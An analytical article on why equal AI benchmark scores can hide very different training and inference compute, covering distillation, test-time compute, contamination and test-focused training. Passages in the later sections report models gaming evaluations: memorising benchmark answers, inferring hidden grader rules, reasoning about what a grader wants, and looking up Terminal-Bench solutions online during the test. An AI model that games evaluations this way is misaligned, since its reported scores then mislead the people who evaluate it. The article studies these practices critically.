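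An inherited base model is easier to spot but still causes confusion. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* reported in its opening lines that training R1 took $294,000. That sum excludes the training of its base model, V3, which cost nineteen times as much. The gap is even larger for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a reasoning model with scores comparable to R1's. Epoch AI estimates that its reinforcement learning took roughly 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute Meta had already used to train the underlying Llama model.

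The compute behind synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, is harder to trace. DeepSeek lists only 5,000 chip-hours for V3's post-training, about $10,000. But the reasoning examples came from an internal R1-series model, and other examples came from DeepSeek-V2.5. The $10,000 does not include the cost of training either model. Epoch AI raises the same problem for GPT-5. If a larger model wrote some of the training data, it isn't obvious whether the larger model's training should count.

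The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP, so regulators have had to decide what to include. The Act's recitals count the computation used in all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models follow this cumulative approach and accept estimates from either operation counts or hardware use. By this rule R1's figure includes V3's and still comes to about a third of the threshold. The recitals cover the computation a model uses to generate synthetic data, but they don't mention the far larger amount used to train that model.

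### Distillation

The same gap matters most for distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. In the original form of the technique the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token. Training minimises

L = −Σ p_teacher(v) × log p_student(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose a text reads "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 6%. The student learns both numbers, and with them the fact that Sydney is a plausible mistake. This carries much more information per token than the single word that actually follows.

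A company outside the teacher's developer usually sees only the text that the teacher writes. It can still collect that text and train on it in the ordinary way, and people now call this distillation too. DeepSeek made its small R1 models like this, by fine-tuning existing models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1, according to the model cards that *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites. (A footnote in Epoch AI's discussion says that these students had access to the teacher's probabilities, which seems to be a mistake.)

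To make the examples, DeepSeek collected problems with checkable answers, had a version of the model attempt each one several times, and kept only the correct, readable solutions. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 more on subjects such as writing and translation. The examples average 5,355 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on the full set once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/4,000 of the compute used to pre-train V3.

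That number is small because it leaves out the compute used to train the student's base model. DeepSeek started from an already capable model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. If Alibaba trained it on the full 18 trillion tokens that DeepSeek's report gives for the Qwen2.5 series, its pre-training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than V3's. Including the training of R1, the teacher, brings the total to about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute figure for this model can therefore be 8 × 10²⁰, 3.5 × 10²⁴ or 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on what one counts.

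Analysts usually stop at the second figure, which leaves out the teacher. Epoch AI's database, for instance, counts the compute of any pre-trained model that serves as a component, but a teacher doesn't qualify because none of its parameters end up in the student. The student's developer also may not know how much compute the teacher took. And because a teacher has its own users and may have many students, adding all of its compute to each student's total would count the same operations many times. Leaving the teacher out is reasonable for estimating how much compute a second model takes once the first exists, but misleading for estimating how much the field needed to reach that capability, or for judging whether the student's developer could have got there alone. DeepSeek reports that its distilled students did better than small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning, so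 at least in this case the teacher was hard to replace.

### What distillation saves

The R1 students come in several sizes, so they give some idea of what survives when the model shrinks. The scores below are the ones Epoch AI compiled. The compute column covers only pre-training, and assumes 18 trillion tokens for every Qwen model:

| Model | Pre-training compute (10²³ FLOP) | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
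|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 35 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 15 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7.6 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.6 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter student used less than a quarter of R1's pre-training compute, yet it scores 95% as high as R1 on MATH and 69% as high on GPQA Diamond. The smallest student scores 86% as high as R1 on MATH, but its 33.8% accuracy on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Epoch AI finds that an ordinary model would need several orders of magnitude more pre-training compute to match the students on MATH, but only several times more to match them on GPQA.

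MATH is so easy for these models that a much weaker one still does well. A student that ties with its teacher on such a test can make distillation look far more efficient than it is. On AIME, which is also a mathematics test, the 7-billion-parameter student reaches only 70% of R1's score, about the same share as on GPQA. Distillation into a small model may preserve mathematical reasoning better than scientific knowledge, but that would explain only part of the difference between the MATH and GPQA results.

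DeepSeek's V3 report has a cleaner test because it compares two versions of one model. Adding reasoning examples distilled from R1 to the post-training of DeepSeek-V2.5 raised its score from 74.6% to 83.2% on MATH-500 and from 31.1% to 37.4% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The average answer on MATH-500 also grew from 769 to 1,510 tokens, so the higher score on that test came with more compute at inference.

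For abilities in general, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce compute several-fold, but describes its evidence as patchy. One example is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most that sixfold saving. Epoch AI also points to OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. In direct comparisons, human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the first example is a saving in tokens and the second a saving in parameters, and neither can be easily converted into a saving in training compute.

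Epoch AI cites an older result that looks more dramatic. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so anyone who had to train both models would have needed 103% of the teacher's training compute.

The mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. This fits the GPQA results, although it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to distillation. A small model has less room to store facts however it is trained, and a few billion tokens of worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming, would not teach it many new ones. Separating the two effects would require comparing distilled models with ordinary models of the same size. Whatever the cause, if two models tie on reasoning problems and the one trained with less compute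 is a small distilled model, the tie is weak evidence that it knows as many facts as the other.

### Disputes over who trained on whose outputs

Outsiders often cannot establish whether a developer used a rival's model as a teacher. In early 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling from the outputs of its Claude models. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic attributed the largest campaign, with more than 13 million exchanges, to MiniMax. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about post-training, suggests a figure of about 10,000 tokens per exchange. Epoch AI multiplied that by a round 10 million exchanges to get 100 billion tokens, more than twenty times the size of the dataset DeepSeek used to train R1's student models. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

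The accusation comes from a competitor, and the public evidence for checking it is weak. Some analysts compare the words and phrases that different models overuse, and these comparisons could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight this deserves, and mentions similar suggestions that Anthropic's models had learned from DeepSeek's. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which might be a result of distillation, but Denain and Wu note that it could equally have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

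After R1's release, people suspected that DeepSeek had trained it on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* that V3's pre-training data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose. It acknowledged that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication." Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other groups' attempts to replicate R1 suggested DeepSeek's recipe for reasoning was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

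The replications cover only the reasoning training, which used at most a few per cent of R1's compute. Nobody has measured how much the base model gained from the OpenAI answers in its pre-training data. Any developer that trains on recent web pages gets some of the same help, so later models tend to benefit from more uncounted compute than earlier ones.

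## Compute spent while taking the test

A developer can raise a finished model's score by giving it more inference compute. Inference takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter for each token, so a model with 37 billion active parameters that reasons for 20,000 tokens uses about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP on one answer, and ten times that for ten attempts.

### Ways to buy a higher score

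The simplest way to use more compute during a test is to let the model reason for longer, so that it can try other approaches and catch some of its mistakes. Developers often offer an effort setting for this. On the standard harness, changing this setting changed GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 45 points.

A developer can also run the model many times on each problem and submit the most common answer. This works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model is right in 40% of attempts and spreads the rest across a dozen wrong answers, a vote over enough attempts will almost always be right. But if half its attempts give the same wrong answer, adding attempts makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

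Voting doesn't work for written proofs, because no two are alike. The model can instead criticise and repair its own drafts. Engineer's Codex's *Generate, Critique, Repair* describes such a system from MiniMax. With one attempt per problem, the underlying model scored 27 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 26 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The full system scored 35 and 36. Its checker is deliberately strict and rejects some good proofs to avoid accepting bad ones.

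Some ways of spending compute during a test can give unequal models the same score. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* reports that repeatedly checking and revising solutions solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Selecting the best of 32 solutions from each model instead gave accuracies of 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively.

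Tools help too, especially those that can check whether an answer is correct. Lean, a proof checker, verifies every step of a formally written proof, so a system can keep trying until a proof passes. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the company's system solved eight of the twelve problems before the university competition ended and the other four over the following days. The first three problems took 110 to 185 minutes and 6 to 8 million tokens each. A score of 12 out of 12 would be correct but would not show the extra days.

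### The claim-level check in VibeThinker-3B

Xu and colleagues combine voting with self-checking in a method that raised VibeThinker-3B's score on AIME 2026 from 94.3% to 97.1%. It has four steps:

1. The model attempts the problem 32 times. For each attempt it gives an answer and five claims on which the answer depends.
2. The model tries to refute or confirm each claim, and marks it 1 if it holds up and 0 if it doesn't.
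3. A program gives each attempt a reliability score, r = (share of claims that held up)⁵.
4. The program groups attempts that reached the same answer, adds up the reliability scores in each group, and submits the answer with the highest total.

The fifth power greatly reduces the weight of doubtful attempts. An attempt counts as 1 if all five claims hold up, 0.33 if four do and 0.08 if three do. Suppose 20 attempts reach a wrong answer with three sound claims each, and 12 reach the right answer with four each. An ordinary vote would choose the wrong answer by 20 to 12, but the weighted totals are 1.6 and 3.9, so the right answer wins. The method needs a model that can spot flaws in its own work. If the model approved every claim, the method would give the same result as an ordinary vote.

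The 2.8-point gain on AIME is less than one more correct answer per run of thirty problems, but it halved the error rate. On GPQA Diamond, which requires more factual knowledge, the method removed only 9% of the errors.

The gain takes a lot of compute for a model of this size. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 94.2% on the same exam. If it uses 37 billion active parameters, as V3 does, then one VibeThinker attempt of the same length takes about a twelfth as many operations. Thirty-two attempts take 2.6 times as many operations as one DeepSeek attempt, before VibeThinker checks any claims. So VibeThinker probably uses much less compute than DeepSeek V3.2 when it scores 94.3%, and more when it scores 97.1%, unless its answers are much shorter. DeepSeek's model could also make 32 attempts.

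### Trading training compute for inference compute

A model trained with less compute is usually smaller, so it needs less compute to write each token. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule that a model's parameter count grows roughly with the square root of its training compute. By that rule, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute has a tenth of the parameters and can write ten times as many tokens for the same number of operations.

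The benefit of extra tokens depends on the test. Gundlach and colleagues related models' scores to the date and to the price of running each benchmark. Among models that offered the best score for their price, their results imply that a tenfold higher price was associated with 1.8 times the odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond and 4.5 times on a mock AIME. Starting from 50%, that would mean about 64% on GPQA and 82% on AIME. These figures compare different models, so they mix the benefit of a larger model with that of longer reasoning and are only a rough guide to how much one model gains from more tokens.

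Whether using less compute in training and more per answer saves compute overall depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a developer saves 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training, but its model, with 37 billion active parameters, must generate 20,000 more tokens per answer to match a rival model of the same size. The extra tokens take about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, so they use up the saving after about 20 billion answers. A service that handled a billion such questions a day would get there in about three weeks, while a laboratory that needed only a few thousand proofs would keep almost all of the saving.

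The exchange also has limits that a larger budget doesn't easily remove. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of a thousand, it needs about 700 independent attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. A person or program then has to identify the successful attempt, which is easy for a formal proof and hard for an essay or a business plan. If the success rate is zero because the model lacks a necessary fact or idea, more attempts don't help, though a search tool might.

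### The 2026 Olympiad

Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 both earned perfect scores of 42 on the IMO, which has six problems that each require a proof and are worth seven points. According to the AFP report in The Standard, the companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and had to submit their solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human intervention and that it submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading.

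The underlying models seem to be fairly small for the frontier. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that Xiaohongshu's model is the lightest of a family of three. The model card for the version released in August, dots studio's *dots3-note-prev*, lists 280 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, but not the training compute or the number of training tokens. If we assume Xiaohongshu used 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V3, pre-training would have taken about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of V3's total.

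The information about Huawei is weaker. An unsigned web article, *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, identifies the underlying model as openPangu 2.0 Pro, with 505 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active.

*Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that Xiaohongshu entered a branch of dots3-note inside an internal harness, which generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The score of 42 belongs to that whole system, so it doesn't show that the model people can download, with 16 billion active parameters, can score 42 by itself. The deadline limited how many hours the system could run, but not how many copies of the model could work in parallel, so we can infer little from it about how much inference compute the system used.

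Other people tested publicly available systems without official grading. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot, and reported on LinkedIn that all four scored 42. The maker of a coding tool ran eight models in its own software and published their scores and prices in Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026). These are the six highest scorers:

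| Model | Score out of 42 | Price of one run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | $1.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |

Fable 5 cost more than five times as much as Sol and scored one point less. Prices varied ninefold among the three models that tied at 30. Moonshot's Kimi K3 lost seven points here but none in Das's test, which shows how much an Olympiad score can vary with the set-up, the grader and luck.

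The prices are also lower than the real cost of getting these scores. Cline ran every model several times and kept the best score on each problem, but counted only the price of the single best run. V4 Flash may therefore not have earned its 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, in any single 12-cent run. Two AI models graded the proofs without knowing who wrote them, and a third settled disagreements. Their grades are weaker evidence that the proofs are correct than grades from the IMO's organisers, but the official results don't include what the proofs cost.

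### Comparing curves instead of single points

With one score and one price per model, a reader can at least rule some models out. Sol scored higher than Kimi K3 and Fable 5 and cost less, and V4 Flash matched or beat the other models in the table for less money. Sol and V4 Flash therefore form the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model scores as high for the same price or less.

To compare the models themselves, one needs each model's score at several budgets. In this invented example, three models take the same test with different amounts of money to spend on each problem:

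| Budget per problem | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | Model C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 40 | 20 | 55 |
| $0.10 | 62 | 40 | 70 |
| $1 | 80 | 62 | 80 |
| $10 | 91 | 80 | 84 |

All three developers could advertise a score of 80%, but B needs ten times as much money as A to reach it. At $1, B scores 18 points lower than A. A and C tie at $1, but C is the better choice for someone with ten cents to spend, and A is better for someone with ten dollars.

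The unit used to measure compute also matters. Tokens work well for comparing one model at different effort settings, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Customers care about dollars, but prices include the seller's profit. Operations are best for judging training methods. The number of operations is twice the number of active parameters times the number of tokens written, summed over all attempts, and somewhat more for very long texts. Outsiders can rarely calculate this for closed models.

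CAISI compared costs in dollars when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. It looked for an American model that was neither significantly weaker on public benchmarks nor significantly more expensive per token, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini qualified. The two were close in overall ability, with combined scores of 800 ± 28 for V4 Pro and 749 ± 46 for GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

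No one could have predicted that range from token prices alone. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $4.50. DeepSeek charged more for new input, $1.74 against $0.75, but only a fifth of OpenAI's price for input it had already stored. If output made up nearly the whole bill, DeepSeek's model would have to write about 1.8 times as many tokens as OpenAI's to cost 41% more.

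CAISI averaged costs over the tasks that both models solved. This compares the models on the same tasks but leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which customers also pay. Choosing the reference model by its token price also excludes American models that cost more per token but might need far fewer tokens.

### How fast the price of a score falls

Models released at different times shouldn't be expected to cost the same to run, even if they score the same. Gundlach and colleagues measured how prices changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price then available, and fitted the equation

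log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast the price falls when the score stays the same. For models on the Pareto frontier, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on the mock AIME. SWE-bench Verified gave 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the 90% interval runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall.

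Part of the decline came from competition and cheaper hardware. The researchers looked at open-weight models, which many companies can host, to remove the effect of profit margins. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME. Hardware for a given level of performance became about 30% cheaper each year. Adjusting for that leaves a roughly threefold annual gain, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms.

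The threefold figure holds only on the Pareto frontier. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than the improvement in hardware alone. The researchers argue that many developers are optimising for other things, such as speed. The figure also measures savings in running a model, so it can't be used as a measure of algorithmic progress in training. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one on more data, which may take more training compute.

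Still, the trend gives a baseline for comparing models with tied scores. At the overall rates for GPQA and AIME, a model released six months after its rival should match the rival's score for 2.3 to 3.4 times less money. A saving of that size would be ordinary progress, not evidence that the newer model's developer is unusually efficient.

The cost of getting the best available score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because record-setting models were larger and reasoned for longer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the price of running the test constant, models on the Pareto frontier improved only about half as fast on GPQA Diamond and 85% as fast on the mock AIME.

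## Training aimed at the test

Two models can also tie because one developer prepared its model for the test and the other didn't. A developer can do this in four main ways, some of which are legitimate.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, is an error, usually an accidental one. *M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a private translation test, notes that contamination can't be undone and becomes more likely as a benchmark ages. Developers filter their data, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists ways questions can get past the filters. For example, a search for matching text misses paraphrases, and a dataset derived from a benchmark can contain the same content in different words. Leaks tend to hide differences between models. A model that could already solve 95% of a test gains at most five points from seeing the answers, while one that could solve 70% may gain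 thirty.

Training on the same kind of task that a benchmark tests is legitimate if the developer wants a model that is good at that task. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for work at a computer's command line, the kind of work that the benchmark Terminal-Bench tests. The developers checked every task for overlap with 3,251 test items from Terminal-Bench and other benchmarks. Such training can produce real skill at command-line work. But it is a mistake to treat the resulting score as a measure of general ability, because this makes a narrow saving in compute look like a general one.

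Developers also use benchmarks to choose between versions of a model. This is normal practice, but it is an error to report the winner's score on the same benchmark as if it were a fresh result. Suppose ten versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the ten will score about three points above its true level on average, and the best of a hundred about five. Many versions are easier to produce when each training run uses less compute, so reporting the winning score can favour the model trained with less compute.

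Reporting only favourable benchmarks misleads readers even when every score is correct. For example, the gap between two equally capable models' scores might average zero across tests, with a standard deviation of five points. If one developer publishes only the half of the tests on which its model did better, that model will appear to lead by about four points. If extra compute mostly improves factual knowledge, leaving out factual tests also hides most of the improvement.

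### Leaks in current models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test questions in four base models, which have had little or no post-training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with its answer, when neither was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a typo, and 80% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

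The researchers then recalculated the average score over 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Baidu's model falls from first to last, but this adjustment is harsh, because the model might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that it solved about 92% of the leaked problems and 86% of the others. Unless it had also memorised problems that it didn't write out, the leak added only about five points to its score of 91%. Its fair average lies between 68.6 and 85.2. That range includes the scores of all three competitors, so although the study shows that the test questions leaked, it doesn't show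 that Baidu's model is the weakest.

Closed models have also been trained on test questions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Flaws in the benchmark make this a bigger advantage. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. One task requires a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 had memorized from the software's release notes that a later version added it.

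GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. The Decoder noted that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in stopping, since contamination can inflate the scores of its rivals, especially open-weight models. However, OpenAI first noticed the contamination in its own models.

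Two other studies found signs of exposure. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed missing parts of existing benchmark questions more often than of newly written ones. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, flagged 13.8% of 513 questions sampled from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and estimated that exposure added three to five points. That estimate is weaker evidence because it relies on matching text and Reddy couldn't inspect the closed models' training data.

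Answers can also leak during the test. Some models looked up Terminal-Bench solutions on the internet, and those attempts now score zero. Searching the training data would not reveal these lookups.

### A test written after training ended

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of a public test with newly written questions. It introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, written by people without help from AI. The researchers matched the two tests for the number of steps in a solution and the size of the answers. Annotators asked to pick the new problem out of a set of five succeeded 22% of the time, barely better than chance. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new ones didn't seem harder.

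Some models scored as much as 8% lower on the new problems than on the original ones. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models scored lower at almost every size, while frontier models scored about the same on both tests. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. Contamination may have raised Phi-2's original score, but it doesn't explain how such a small model matched a much larger one on the new problems.

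A more recent check also found little inflation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used 90 models' scores on MATH-500 to predict their scores on AIME 2025. If the exam's questions had leaked, models released after the exam should have scored higher than predicted. They scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The method can't detect mathematics training that raises both scores equally.

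In software engineering, models' scores differed much more on a new set of questions. In May 2026 the startup Datacurve released DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks. Epoch AI notes that Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the public projects they concern. VentureBeat reports that the leading models had scored within a narrow band on an older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 scored 70%, sixteen points more than its nearest competitor, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 8%. The new tasks are also long and difficult, so we can't tell how much of the wider spread came from removing leaked questions and how much from the added difficulty.

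Training a model on problems in the same style as a test's also improves its answers to new questions in that style, so a new test of the same kind won't reveal that training. The new test also stays new only until the next models come out, since they may have been trained on its questions.

### Reworded questions

Changing the details of an old question takes less work than writing a new one. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared GSM8K problems with copies in which only the numbers differed. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, made 6% more logical errors on the copies, and GPT-4o made about 1% more. Llama 3.2 3B made 2% fewer. Memorising the originals could hardly make the copies easier than the originals, so differences of a point or two in this experiment are probably noise.

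A benchmark called MaxxBench makes larger changes, altering the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on both versions in the same harness:

| Model | Original tasks (%) | Altered tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8 | 62.5 |

Both models did much worse on the altered tasks, and Kimi's lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5. DeepSWE was only about six months old by then. The drop could mean that the developers had tuned their models to the original tasks, or that the altered tasks are harder for any model. Telling these explanations apart would require testing a model that had certainly never seen the originals.

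Terminal-Bench, which grades answers with hidden tests, provides more direct evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, without specifying how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. While solving tasks normally, it mentioned apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. An AI judge counted these cases, so some may be mistaken.

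Rewording the test questions can also fail to reveal training aimed at the test. If the change is slight, a memorised solution may still work, and a model trained on hundreds of similar problems will do as well on the new version as on the old.

### Private tests

Evaluators can also keep their questions secret. The study that audited who had run the tests on 17 benchmarks did so to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In 2026, the gap was about four to six months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and about eight to ten months on the eight with private questions.

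The study set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview, so the gap is 4.3 months at any threshold where o1-preview was the first closed model to cross and R1 the first open-weight one. The study dates each gap by the open-weight model, and counts a pair of models only once per benchmark, even if they cross several thresholds. Across the resulting measurements, about 110 in total, both gaps were smallest around R1's release and have grown since.

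The difference between public and private tests fits the idea that developers of open-weight models filter out test questions less carefully or train more for public benchmarks. The researchers suspect both. But several other things could widen the gap on private tests:

- *Hosting.* To keep questions secret, some evaluators run Chinese open-weight models through outside companies that promise not to store data. A faulty set-up there lowers the model's score.
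- *Missing models.* Few benchmarks test every model. If an evaluator skipped the first open-weight model that would have crossed a threshold, the clock runs too long. The researchers had an AI model judge which measurements to reject for this reason, and overruled it in some cases. Evaluators also tend to test more closed models, which gives those models more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.
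- *Unequal access.* OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and the makers of ARC-AGI have sent semi-private questions to closed models through their developers' servers. Both could help closed models cross thresholds sooner.
- *Different subjects.* All three benchmarks that the study classes as reasoning tests are private, and reasoning shows the largest gap. Open-weight models may simply be weaker at those tasks.

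The extra four months are therefore a reason to distrust a tie on a public test, but they don't measure how much the score was inflated by training for the test.

Results from a single company's private tests are even harder to interpret. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3, which matched GPT-5.6 on coding benchmarks, performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6 on most of LatchBio's biology tests. The model also devoted much of its reasoning to what a "grader" would want, even when there was no grader. This suggests heavy training on graded tasks, but the difference in scores could also mean that Kimi K3 is better at programming than at biology.

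Secrecy also makes a test's faults harder to find, because outsiders can't audit questions they can't see. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which led the company to estimate that about 30% were broken. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

### The same preparation for every model

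The first three checks look for leaked or overfamiliar questions, but none of them removes the advantage of practice on the same kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, proposed giving every model that practice before testing it. They compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K, and fitted this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

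A is accuracy, C is pre-training compute, and r is the score from guessing. Models score no better than guessing below the level of compute set by c, and above it accuracy rises at a rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy at equal compute. The researchers chose that date because by then developers had begun to describe adding question-and-answer data to pre-training or choosing their data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores.

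At equal compute, the newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same examples, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the newer models' remaining lead was small and no longer statistically significant on either test. Newer models had also raised the best score available at each level of compute, but the extra training shrank this improvement to a sixth of its original size.

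Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, the researchers gave the extra training only to some of the older models, and those models gained a lead similar to the one the newer models originally had. In the second, they changed the question format. On MMLU, a model normally sees four options and picks a letter. When the researchers instead checked which answer the model rated as the most likely continuation of the question, the newer models' lead vanished. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models led only when the questions were changed from that format to multiple-choice. If leaked answers had been the main cause, changing the format should have mattered much less.

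This kind of practice takes very little compute. The mathematics examples contain about 200 million tokens, and each model trained on them three times. For a model pre-trained on two trillion tokens, that adds 0.03% to its training compute. On MMLU, older models needed about 10²² FLOP of pre-training before they did better than guessing. After training on 64,000 practice questions, models pre-trained with 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP could also beat guessing. Someone who didn't know about the practice would see a 17-fold gain in efficiency.

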